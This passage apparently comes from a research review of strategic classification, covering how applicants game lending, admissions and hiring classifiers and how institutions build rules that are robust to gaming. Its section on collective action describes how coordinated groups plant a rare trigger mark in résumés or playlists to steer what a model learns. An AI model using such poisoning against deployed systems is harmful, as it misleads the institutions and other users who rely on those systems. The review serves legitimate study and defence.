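As an alternative, they propose that each person best responds to θ + ξ instead of θ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². An applicant who thinks the cut-off is $4,700 stops $300 short of the real one. Another thinks it is $5,400 and spends $32 more than necessary. A third, who has $3,000 and thinks the cut-off is $5,800, gives up because the extra $2,800 would cost $224. The error affects what people aim for, so they never spend more than the loan is worth to them. Adding random noise to their final balances would break that limit.

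These errors spread out the spike and fill in the gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, even if some people never respond, there is then always a cut-off that is at least locally stable, meaning that small adjustments don't improve it. The optimal cut-off is never higher than under perfect best response, and in simulations it fell as σ grew.

A lender could estimate σ by asking a sample of applicants where they think the cut-off is, but the guarantee for this procedure is loose. If the lender uses an estimate s² in place of the true σ², its error rate exceeds the best achievable rate by at most √(m |σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²)), where m is the number of features. With one feature and an s² that is 10% too high, this bound is 32 percentage points. The actual excess may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

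### Biased response

Ebrahimi and colleagues found mistakes that did not cancel out on average, contrary to what noisy response assumes. In September 2024, they asked 100 Americans to advise a family member on a college application that an AI system would use to predict admission. Participants divided ten hours between improving a résumé and a cover letter, and half of the conditions added an interview and a LinkedIn profile. All participants saw an accurate bar chart of how much each item counted. Each of the first four hours spent on an item raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

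| What participants saw | Participants | Found the best division of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two items, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four items, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two items, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four items, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the items had unequal weights, people spent too little time on the one with the most weight. The best plan was to spend eight hours on it, but they fell short by an average of 2.1 hours with two items and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-item version, 18 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, though the best plan was to spend none. Some participants also favoured the résumé because it started with a lower score, even when it had no more weight than the cover letter.

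This was a small experiment with a hypothetical applicant, and some of the mistakes may have been arithmetic errors. Everyone was told that an AI system was making the predictions, so the results cannot show whether people would have divided their time differently for a human admissions officer. The experiment does show that full disclosure doesn't produce best responses, even in a task where people can change only two things.

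Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that applicants who are bad at gaming a classifier can either help or harm the institution using it. If qualified people misjudge the classifier's weights and stop short while unqualified people overshoot, the institution accepts the wrong people and would have done better with perfectly rational applicants.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a classifier around *prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In their model, applicants weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a rough idea of where they stand, and misjudge probabilities. They treat a probability p as if it were

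w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.6, people treat a 5% chance of acceptance as about 13%, and an 80% chance as about 60%. Someone with a small chance may therefore try too hard, and someone with a good chance may not bother. A classifier designed for rational applicants can then make two kinds of error. It can guard against gaming that never happens and so refuse good applicants, which Lv, Mao and colleagues call *over-defence*, or it can fail to stop people who go further than a rational person would, which they call *under-defence*.

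When applicants were biased, the classifier designed for biased applicants was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate across six datasets than one designed for rational applicants. On credit data, its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 69.5% for the other classifier. When applicants were rational, it was about 3 points less accurate on a dataset of adults' incomes and about as accurate on the others. But the applicants were simulated, with the same kinds of bias that the classifier was designed for. The experiments therefore show how much a lender could gain by knowing its applicants' biases, but they don't test whether real applicants have those biases.

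### Guessing the rule and copying others

Applicants who don't know the rule can learn about it from the lender's decisions. Suppose an applicant with $4,000 thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be $5,000 or $7,000. Raising the balance to $5,000 costs $80 for a half chance of a $200 benefit, an expected gain of $20. Raising it to $7,000 costs $240, which is more than the loan is worth, so the applicant tries $5,000. If the lender refuses, the applicant knows the cut-off is $7,000 and gives up, having wasted $80.

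*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng et al., 2026) applies this idea to an institution that publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using, such as equal acceptance rates for different groups, without revealing which one it has chosen. People start by assuming each rule is equally likely, choose the change to their features with the best expected result, and update their beliefs after each decision. Lv, Zheng and colleagues prove that these beliefs converge on the true rule, and that hiding the rule completely makes people put more effort into changing their features. Convergence requires repeated attempts, which is a reasonable assumption for a seller who lists products on a website every day, but not for someone who applies for a mortgage twice in their life.

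People can also copy someone who got a loan instead of working out the rule themselves. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) describes earlier work by Barsotti and colleagues in which more imitation meant less damage to classification. The paper's own model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread when they do better than the alternatives. Unqualified users can improve their features or, more easily, fake them, and qualified users can leave their features alone or make an effort to raise them further. Institutions choose a low, medium or high threshold, and successful thresholds spread among them too.

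In the basic version, institutions tend to become strict, and qualified users spend resources meeting a standard that should not have been necessary. Better detection of faking reduces this burden. If strict institutions also tell unsuccessful users how to improve, the model can cycle: users improve, institutions relax, faking returns and institutions become strict again. No single best response describes such a population, because the best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. The model is purely theoretical, and Couto and colleagues do not fit it to data on real borrowers.

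### When language models make gaming cheaper

Adapting to a classifier can also suddenly become easier for everyone. Language models can write a polished cover letter or personal statement in minutes, and the best-response model predicts how this changes the value of such documents.

Suppose an employer asks for a tailored cover letter, and each applicant will spend up to two hours to get an interview. The letter takes a strong applicant one hour and a weak applicant three, so only strong applicants write one. If 40 of 100 applicants are strong, the employer gets 40 letters. With a language model, anyone can write the letter in ten minutes. The employer now gets 100 letters, and they no longer help it identify the 40 strong applicants.

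Reducing the effort of writing a polished letter matters less for how much it is reduced than for whether it drops below what acceptance is worth to the applicant. If a language model only cut a weak applicant's time from three hours to two and a half, the letters would be just as informative. Making polish easier can also remove an unfair barrier. A strong applicant writing in a second language might also have needed three hours without the model, and the employer would have missed them.

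Language models may also make people's responses more accurate. An applicant who asks a chatbot what the employer in a job advertisement is looking for has less to guess, which corresponds to a smaller σ in the noisy-response model. Applicants would then cluster more closely around whatever the rule rewards, as perfect best response predicts. But if chatbots give everyone the same bad advice, applicants' errors will no longer cancel out. An employer could tell these cases apart by checking, separately for applicants who did and did not use a language model, whether letters still predict job performance.

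### Acting together

A single applicant treats the classifier as fixed, because one record among thousands has almost no effect on training. A group that coordinates its data can change what the classifier learns, which researchers call *algorithmic collective action*. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyses how large the group has to be to do this.

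Suppose freelancers on a job platform want its software to credit them with a certain skill. They agree to put an unusual mark in their résumés, such as a rare formatting character, and to list the skill. The software learns to associate the mark with the skill, and afterwards credits the skill to anyone who uses the mark. Let α be the group's share of the training data and ξ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. If the platform trains the best possible classifier, the strategy works on at least

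1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

of résumés. The rarer the mark, the less the group has to compete with other résumés over what it means. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains it, a group with 0.1% of the data can succeed at least 90% of the time.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that assigned up to ten computing skills to each. The group consistently controlled the outcome with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When members could not change the listed skills, and only people who already had the skill added the mark, the group needed about 10% of those people, or 1% to 5% of all résumés. It could then get the skill onto the model's list, but could not reliably make it the top prediction. Better-trained models were easier to influence.

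The difference matters for lending because borrowers cannot choose their own labels. A group could train a lender's model to treat a harmless phrase on the application form as a sign of a good borrower, but only if members who use the phrase repay their loans.

Such groups are also hard to start. Suppose that joining means giving up a tenth of the value of complete success, and that people who stay out still get 80% of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group already succeeds more than half the time. The group needs outside support or members with other motives until it reaches that point, after which it can sustain itself.

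Some people have other motives, such as music fans who want to promote a new song. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied how fans could do this by adding the song to their own playlists. They took a recommendation model that Deezer had deployed and trained it on Spotify playlists. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist had little effect. Fans did much better by placing it just before songs that were popular within the group, or just after songs that were rare overall. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single placement after one of them could dominate what the model learned about which song should come next.

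With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations reached up to 25 times its share of the training data. At that peak, it was recommended 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of appearances. Other recommendations changed little, and no particular rival artist lost out. The experiment ran offline, so it doesn't show how listeners would react or whether Deezer would notice and respond.

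Real campaigns often consist of several groups with different sizes and aims. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case and gives bounds that each group can calculate from partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

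## Measuring how easily each feature can be changed

The lender in the earlier examples knew that each $1,000 borrowed to inflate a balance cost the applicant $80. A real lender would have to find this out. The most direct way is to pay people to change a feature and see how far they change it, as Björkegren and colleagues did in their smartphone experiment in Kenya. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) revised their first analysis, published in 2020, and some of the main figures changed considerably.

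### Paying people to change one habit

Lenders in Kenya already use phone records to decide who gets small loans, and some borrowers game the system. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones.

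The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location, but not the content of calls or messages. Participants received a new offer through the app each week. In some weeks they earned the same amount whatever they did, which gave the researchers a record of their normal habits. In other weeks they earned money for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers were penalties, such as losing 3 shillings for each call received during working hours.

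The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so a holiday or a change in call prices should not be mistaken for a response to the payments. The researchers also worried that people would find better tricks over time than they could in a week, so they held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with all participants when they joined.

Each extra cent paid per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, while each extra cent paid per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. The estimate for texts has a standard error of 16, so on its own it could be due to chance. Taken together, the responses to all the payments are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

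### From responses to costs

Suppose the app pays α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where x_k is how often someone does behaviour k in a week and β_k is the payment each time. Changing behaviour k by m costs the person ½c_k m². This is the quadratic cost described earlier, with a half added to simplify the algebra. The person keeps going until one more action costs as much as it earns, which happens when c_k m = β_k, so m = β_k / c_k. For all behaviours at once, the best response is

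x(β) = x + C⁻¹β,

where x is the person's normal behaviour and C is a grid of numbers with the costs c_k on its diagonal. The other entries of C allow for pairs of behaviours that are easier or harder to change together. Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate these precisely, so they set them to zero.

The formula turns responses into costs. If paying one cent more per call leads to two more calls, c is about 0.5.

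| Behaviour | Estimated cost (c) | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.480 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |

The pattern makes sense because texts are cheaper than calls, and people control the calls they make more than the calls they receive. It was also harder for participants to change how much their texting varied from day to day than to change the total.

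People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The researchers modelled this by dividing all of each person's costs by a gaming ability, γ_i. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier than everyone else, so most of the variation came from something the survey didn't capture.

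Quadratic costs imply that doubling a payment doubles the response, and this was roughly true in the data. But people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The app offered few penalties, so the evidence on them is limited. This is unfortunate because the rules for predicting income penalised texting.

### Putting the response inside least squares

Ordinary least squares chooses α and β to minimise the average of

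(y − α − β′x)²,

where β′x is shorthand for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and y is the payment that the person ought to receive. This assumes that x will stay the same when the rule comes into use. The robust method replaces x with the best response and minimises the average of

(y − α − β′(x + C_i⁻¹β))²,

where C_i is person i's own cost matrix. The weights β now appear twice, once in the rule and once in the behaviour it causes, just as θ appears twice in the performative risk. The researchers don't know the gaming ability of each future applicant, so they average over the range of abilities they found in the experiment.

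To see what this does to the weights, consider how much gaming adds to person i's payment:

γ_i × (β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ + …).

Gaming damages the predictions because people differ in how good they are at it, so two people with the same income get different payments. If everyone had the same γ, everyone's payment would rise by the same amount, and the institution could cancel the rise by lowering α. The institution can limit the damage by reducing the weights on features that are easy to change, where β²/c is large.

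The rules for predicting income show the effect. Weights are in cents per action.

| Feature | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

With the estimated costs, the sum in brackets is 5.4 cents for the standard rule and 1.2 cents for the robust rule. A given difference in gaming ability therefore distorts payments about 4.5 times as much under the standard rule. Texts sent account for 4.5 of the standard rule's 5.4 cents. The robust rule reduces the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%, so it relies relatively more on calls.

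Both rules also used LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and drops the least useful features. This limited each rule to at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen. LASSO alone does not protect against gaming. One simulation had a highly predictive feature that was easy to fake and a less predictive one that was hard to fake. As the penalty increased, LASSO dropped the hard-to-fake feature first.

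Gaming can make predictions more accurate. If the people an institution wants to find are also better at gaming, a large response helps identify them. In one simulation of this kind, gaming reduced the standard rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, while the robust rule's error was 10.4. The robust rule's weights were almost the same as the standard rule's, but its α was much lower, which cancelled the average rise in payments from gaming. The simulation assumed that the designer knew how easily each person in the training data could game, which a real institution may not know.

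### Results in use

In the last weeks of the experiment, from November 2019 to January 2020, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if their phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person's payment to depend on either the standard rule or the robust one. They also randomly assigned whether people saw only the offer or also saw the exact formula and a calculator for working out their earnings.

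For income, the correct payment was proportional to the person's true income, up to a maximum of 1,000 shillings (about $10). The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between each person's payment and the correct one. They repeated this for seven other traits, including intelligence, marital status and how much people used their phones.

| Error | Standard rule | Robust rule |
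|---|---|---|
| Income, rule hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Income, rule disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |
| All eight traits, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| All eight traits, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower across the eight traits, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), as there were only 90 weekly results for one rule and 74 for the other. When the rule was hidden, the two versions performed about equally.

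The 2020 version gave average errors of $4.93 and $4.31 with disclosure, and $4.00 and $3.80 without. It covered only three traits, and the standard errors were between $0.41 and $0.59, so its results do not reliably show that either rule was better.

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one raised the error by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The 2020 estimate was about 8%. If an institution already used the robust rule in secret and then disclosed it, its error would rise more, by about 11%, because it would start from a lower error.

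### Forecasting the cost of disclosure

An institution might want to know how much disclosing its rule would increase error before it does so, since it can't make the rule secret again. In principle it can estimate this, because it can measure how easily people change each feature without revealing the rule. It can pay people to change many features without saying which ones count. Björkegren and colleagues report that their model predicts a 9.8% increase in error from switching to a disclosed robust rule, close to the actual 9.3%.

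Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) re-estimated the costs used in that forecast after the experiment, because they found that their original procedure had not reached the best solution. Predictions based on the original costs, given in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imply an increase of only about 4%. The model also greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

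It was better at predicting which disclosed rules would do worse than others, but only when it allowed for unexplained differences in gaming ability. Without them, it was no better than assuming that nobody would game. The researchers had to choose the size of these differences. They initially picked a size that made the robust rules noticeably different from the standard ones. They kept it after checking the first few weeks of results, but a lender without such results would have to guess the size.

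### Why lending may be different

Phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation in participants' incomes, which makes the typical error about 1.3% smaller than if everyone received the same average payment, a rule nobody can game. The standard income rule therefore had very little accuracy to lose to gaming.

Most of the evidence for the robust method comes from other traits, and four of the eight were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts someone sent in their first week. In the 2020 results, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was $1.75 for phone activity but only about $0.20 each for income and intelligence. Predicting how much someone texts from their texts is much easier than predicting whether they will repay a loan, and that prediction is also much easier to disrupt by paying them to text. Björkegren and colleagues also favoured traits for which the two rules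 differed substantially, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming.

The weekly payments were similar in size to a typical Kenyan digital loan (about $4.80), but participants did not have to repay them and had only a week to respond to each offer. Borrowers with months to prepare and the prospect of larger loans later might game a score more. A commercial score might also use far more than three features and combine them in ways that are harder to understand, which could lead people to game it less or to game it badly. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

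### Cheaper estimates

Paying more than a thousand people for several months is expensive, and the researchers still estimated the difficulty of changing only about 60 of the roughly 1,000 features. They chose mainly features that predicted the traits well before anyone had a reason to manipulate them, along with similar alternatives. Björkegren and colleagues note that this selection could miss a feature that predicts less well at first but is hard to fake. They suggest using the estimates for similar features to fill in the missing ones.

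They also estimated the costs by surveying people. For example, they told respondents that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid two cents for each. The 2020 paper describes 177 experts whose answers implied costs that had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental ones. In the revised figures, there are 171 respondents and the correlation is only 0.30. Only 13 of the respondents were experts in a relevant field, and 158 were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

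The respondents' main mistake was to underestimate how much harder some features are to change than others. Their answers implied that calling was about 1.4 times as hard to change as texting, while the ratio estimated from the experiment was about 14.

Even so, these guesses were useful for predicting income. In simulations based on the experimental costs, the standard income rule had an error of $3.88 when disclosed, compared with $3.64 for a robust rule built from the survey and $3.59 for one built from the experiment. The survey therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence. A rough estimate of costs may help mostly because it lowers the weights on all features that people can change, even if it gets their order partly wrong.

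A still simpler method is to ban the features that are easiest to change. When the researchers limited the standard method to the half of the features that were hardest to change, its simulated error for income under disclosure was $3.60, almost as good as the robust rule's. For intelligence, the ban made predictions slightly worse than doing nothing, because it removed useful information. The ban also requires knowing which features are harder to change.

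Some respondents found loopholes that a cost estimate could miss. One realized that if calls cost 4 cents a minute and the study paid 2 cents a second, two friends could make a large profit by leaving a line open all day. A lender can also use market prices to find such loopholes without a survey, and to predict how gaming will change if, for example, calls become cheaper.

### Inferring costs from past releases

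A lender that has used scoring rules before may already have data on how people respond to them. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called *revealed preference*. The lender can use the same reasoning to estimate how hard each feature is to change.

Suppose the lender has applicants' balances from before and after it announced its $5,000 cut-off. Only people who originally had at least $2,500 raised their balances to $5,000. If a loan is worth $200 to them, adding $2,500 must cost about $200, or $80 per $1,000. If the lender has underestimated the loan's value and it is really worth $400, the cost is $160 per $1,000. The lender would still correctly predict that people will add up to $2,500 to reach a different cut-off, because that prediction depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit.

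The inference goes wrong if some applicants haven't heard about the cut-off. They leave their balances alone, and the lender may conclude that raising a balance is hard for them. A lender that makes its estimates while the rule is secret is therefore likely to overestimate how hard features are to change, and will be unprepared for the amount of gaming when the rule gets out. In Kenya, the average change in a behaviour was in the rewarded direction in about 75% of cases when people could see the rule, but in about 39% when they could not.

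Comparing behaviour before and after a release also fails to separate gaming from other changes in the environment. Björkegren and colleagues extend their method to institutions that already use a rule, whose records may already contain gamed data, but the method still needs random variation in the weight of every feature. A lender could show applicants rules with small random differences, but it would then be treating similar people differently.

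Most applicants also apply only once, so the lender never sees them under two different rules. To test the method on this kind of data, the researchers repeatedly kept one randomly chosen week of paid behaviour for each participant and re-estimated the costs. Averaged over many repetitions, the results had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original estimates. The method therefore works on average, but a lender would have only one such dataset, and the estimated effect of technical skill varied widely between repetitions. Its standard deviation was more than ten times the size of the estimate from the full data, and about 70% of repetitions gave a higher value than that estimate.

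In 2018, Jinshuo Dong and colleagues studied a decision-maker who learns only by releasing a series of rules. Björkegren and colleagues explain that this decision-maker sees how people respond to each rule but doesn't know what they want or how hard it is for them to change their features. A lender could also estimate the distribution map by fitting a model to data collected under different rules. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this introduces estimation error. The error is likely to be largest for rules unlike any the lender has tried, which are the rules for which it most needs a forecast.

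## Training a classifier that anticipates gaming

A lender that knows roughly how hard each feature is to change can look for a rule that will still work after applicants respond to it. Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the lender moves first by publishing a rule f, which gives +1 to the people it accepts and −1 to the people it refuses. Each applicant then makes their best response. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so applicants change their features only if they can get accepted by spending less than 2.

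Because only applicants' original features determine the right decision, giving a loan to a good borrower who inflated a balance is not a mistake.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, people above 5 are qualified, each extra point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 2. If the institution publishes a cut-off of 5, everyone above 3 will reach it, so the 20% of applicants between 3 and 5 get in without being qualified. If it publishes a cut-off of 7, only people above 5 will reach it. The institution then makes no mistakes, although qualified people with scores below 7 have to bear the cost of raising them.

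This version of the game assumes that the institution knows exactly who is qualified. In the more realistic version, the institution knows the cost function but has only a sample of labelled cases, which it must collect before anyone starts gaming.

### Costs that reduce the search to one number

The search for the best rule is easy when the cost function is *separable*, which means that it has the form

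c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

c₁ depends only on where someone starts, and c₂ only on where they end up. The books in the admissions example fit this form. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more, so both terms are the price of the books in the house, c₁ before the purchase and c₂ after it.

Under any rule, however complicated, applicants who want to be accepted will aim for the accepted profile with the lowest c₂. If that lowest value is s, the change is worthwhile for an applicant when s − c₁(x) is less than 2. Who gets in therefore depends only on s. A neural network with an intricate boundary admits the same people as the simple rule "accept anyone whose c₂ is at least s", so the institution only has to find the best s.

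Hardt and colleagues' algorithm does this in four steps:

1. For each person in the sample, find the highest threshold they would pay to reach. This is the largest possible value of c₂ that is no more than c₁(x) + 2.
2. Make a list of these thresholds, and add one that is so high that it accepts nobody.
3. For each threshold s on the list, predict that everyone with c₁(x) of at least s − 2 will get in, and count the mistakes.
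4. Publish the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

A threshold between two neighbouring ones on the list cannot produce fewer mistakes, because the number of mistakes changes only when someone in the sample gains or loses a place.

Suppose the sample contains two unqualified people, with scores of 2 and 4, and three qualified people, with scores of 5.5, 6 and 9. The algorithm tries thresholds of 4, 6, 7.5, 8 and 10 (the maximum score), which produce 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 mistakes respectively. Accepting nobody produces 3. The algorithm therefore publishes 7.5. In the whole population, this threshold admits everyone above 5.5 and wrongly refuses 5% of applicants. A larger sample would include people closer to 5 and bring the threshold closer to 7.

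The algorithm is fast even when the true rule for who is qualified is too complicated for any fast method to learn. This is possible because, under a separable cost, any two applicants with the same c₁ get the same decision, so the institution has no use for the finer details of who is qualified. The algorithm comes close to the best accuracy that any published rule can achieve under gaming, but that accuracy may be low.

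Separable costs can also behave oddly, because changes in different features can cancel out. With several features, the simplest separable cost is max{0, Σ α_i(x′_i − x_i)}, which depends only on the weighted net change. If savings and income have the same α, an applicant can show $1,000 more in savings and $1,000 less in income at zero cost. The linear cost described earlier, Σ c_i |x′_i − x_i|, counts both changes.

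Applicants may also have several ways to change their features and choose the one with the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable costs. Any cost function on a finite population has this form if k is large enough, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with k.

*Strategic Classification* proves that, for general costs, finding the best rule is *NP-hard*. A fast method for finding it would also solve a large family of problems, such as deciding whether a long logical formula can be true, for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The problem is hard because accepting one profile also admits everyone who can reach it, so the institution can't judge profiles one at a time. It remains NP-hard even if the institution knows the right decision for everyone in the population, and even if costs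 behave like distances. But the proof only covers getting within a margin of the best accuracy that shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point.

### The first test, on spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They used 15 features and gave each a rough score by hand for how hard it would be for a spammer to change. A spammer can easily write more words, for example, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two groups with a straight boundary and doesn't account for gaming.

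The algorithm was deliberately given the wrong costs. Its cost for changing each feature included random errors, and the simulated spammers also faced a quadratic cost that the algorithm did not account for. It still beat the SVM when there was only a small amount of gaming. A hybrid that treated the SVM's own score as a hard-to-fake feature did even better over a range of conditions.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, repeated the test and got less encouraging results. A standard classifier was 81% accurate without gaming and about 54% accurate with it. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the spammers' costs were almost linear, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the quadratic part grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method stayed at about 80% when the quadratic part made up at least a fifth of the cost.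 However, they gave their method the correct costs, so the comparison mainly shows how much knowing those costs improves accuracy.

### Learning through the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method doesn't need separable costs. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss on the training data *after* everyone has responded:

Σ ℓ(Δ_θ(x_i), y_i; θ),

where Δ_θ(x_i) is person i's best response to the model θ. Most machine learning methods minimise a loss by *gradient descent*. They work out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, adjust the parameters to reduce it, and repeat. This fails here because best responses jump. If a lender raises its cut-off from $5,000 to $5,001, an applicant with $3,000 follows it up, but an applicant who could only just afford $5,000 drops back to their original balance.

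To avoid this problem, Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sharp boundary between refusal and acceptance with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that each simulated applicant's best move changes gradually as the model changes. A solver finds that move and calculates how it would shift if the model's parameters changed. Gradient descent can then account for both the model's decisions and the applicants' moves.

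The tests used data on spam, credit-card defaults, card fraud and companies in financial distress. On each dataset, the method was far more accurate under gaming than a model that ignored gaming, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model when nobody games. On the company data, where firms could change only their most recent accounts, it beat a standard neural network by about 15 percentage points. All the responses were simulated, and the method was given the costs of gaming.

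Another of their experiments shows that anticipating the wrong response can make a classifier less accurate than not accounting for gaming at all. They created artificial data in which people could move only along a curve. A classifier trained without accounting for gaming was 89% accurate. One trained to anticipate gaming, but on the assumption that people could move in any direction, was 52% accurate. One that first learned the curve from the data was 98% accurate.

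### Neural networks

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method works only if the model's score is linear in whatever people can change. Most research on gaming has made similar assumptions because they make gaming easier to counter. If the boundary is straight and effort is measured by the ordinary distance moved, everyone who games moves in the same direction, and the institution can compensate by shifting the boundary, as it did by raising the cut-off from 5 to 7. With a curved boundary, people move in different directions, and the institution may be unable to compensate.

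Suppose a benefits office wants to help households with incomes between $20,000 and $21,000, and people can misstate their income by up to $1,000 in either direction. Any rule that accepts a reported income also accepts everyone whose true income is within $1,000 of it. The accepted range is therefore at least $2,000 wide, so no rule can accept only the households the office wants to help. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) prove in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that this kind of limit applies to every type of model. A large enough neural network can approximate any boundary when people don't game it, but when they do, it can't produce small or narrow accepted regions, or sharp corners that point out of an accepted region.

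In the worst case, where each qualified person has unqualified people nearby on all sides, no rule can do better than giving everyone the same decision. In experiments on artificial data, the best achievable accuracy fell as the two groups overlapped more and as people could move further. Even when the groups overlapped heavily, the best curved boundary was much better than the best straight one.

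*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) presents a way to train neural networks under these conditions. The method looks for the lowest-cost change that would get each person accepted, then checks that it costs less than 2, rather than weighing benefit against cost. It solves this standard constrained optimisation problem with Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable penalties for breaking the constraints. The method can miss some ways of gaming a neural network, but it finds many more than the older method of following the gradient of a smoothed objective. On one dataset of bank customers, the older method found a way to game a network for 0.4% of people and the new one for 12.8%, so a bank that tested its network with the older method would have wrongly concluded that it was almost impossible to game.

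For training, they split the effect of a small change in the parameters into two parts:

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ).

The term ∂ℓ/∂θ is the effect on the loss if people stay where they are, and the remaining term is the effect of their moving in response. A simpler approach simulates the responses and then ignores the remaining term when adjusting the model. Geary and colleagues compared the approaches on nine datasets with simulated gaming. These are the accuracies on four of them, including the two on which the full method did not come top:

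| Dataset | Ordinary training | Older response, term ignored | New response, term ignored | New response, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 64.5% |

The full method was best or joint best on seven of the nine datasets, which falls short of the paper's claim that it is "consistently" better. It never beat ordinary training by more than about 5 percentage points. On the mobile dataset it was more than 20 points behind the version that ignored the extra term, so a developer would have to try both. The older method did worse than ordinary training on six datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The experiments used only one type of neural network.

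### Models that learn from a table without retraining

*Tabular foundation models* are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender can give such a model a table of past borrowers, and the model will predict, without further training, whether a new applicant will repay. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* that these models lose accuracy under simulated gaming and accept more unqualified people as gaming increases.

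To fix this, they take some of the past borrowers in the table, calculate how each would have changed their features to game the model, and add the altered records with the original outcomes. The table might then contain the same defaulted borrower twice, once with a balance of $3,000 and once with a balance of $5,000. The model can learn from such pairs that a balance of $5,000 may not be a good predictor of repayment.

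This made the model more accurate under gaming than the alternatives Lv and colleagues tested, including when the simulated applicants had different costs from the ones used to alter the table. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 or so examples, and the model lost very little accuracy when nobody gamed. However, they calculate the altered records from people's responses to the original model. Real applicants would respond to the adapted model, and the method doesn't account for those responses.

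### When there is only one chance

All these methods need a cost function. A lender that can release many models can learn from how applicants respond to each one, but some institutions can't experiment. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) gives the examples of financial regulation, where repeated changes may be impractical, and vaccination during an epidemic, where the first policy has to work.

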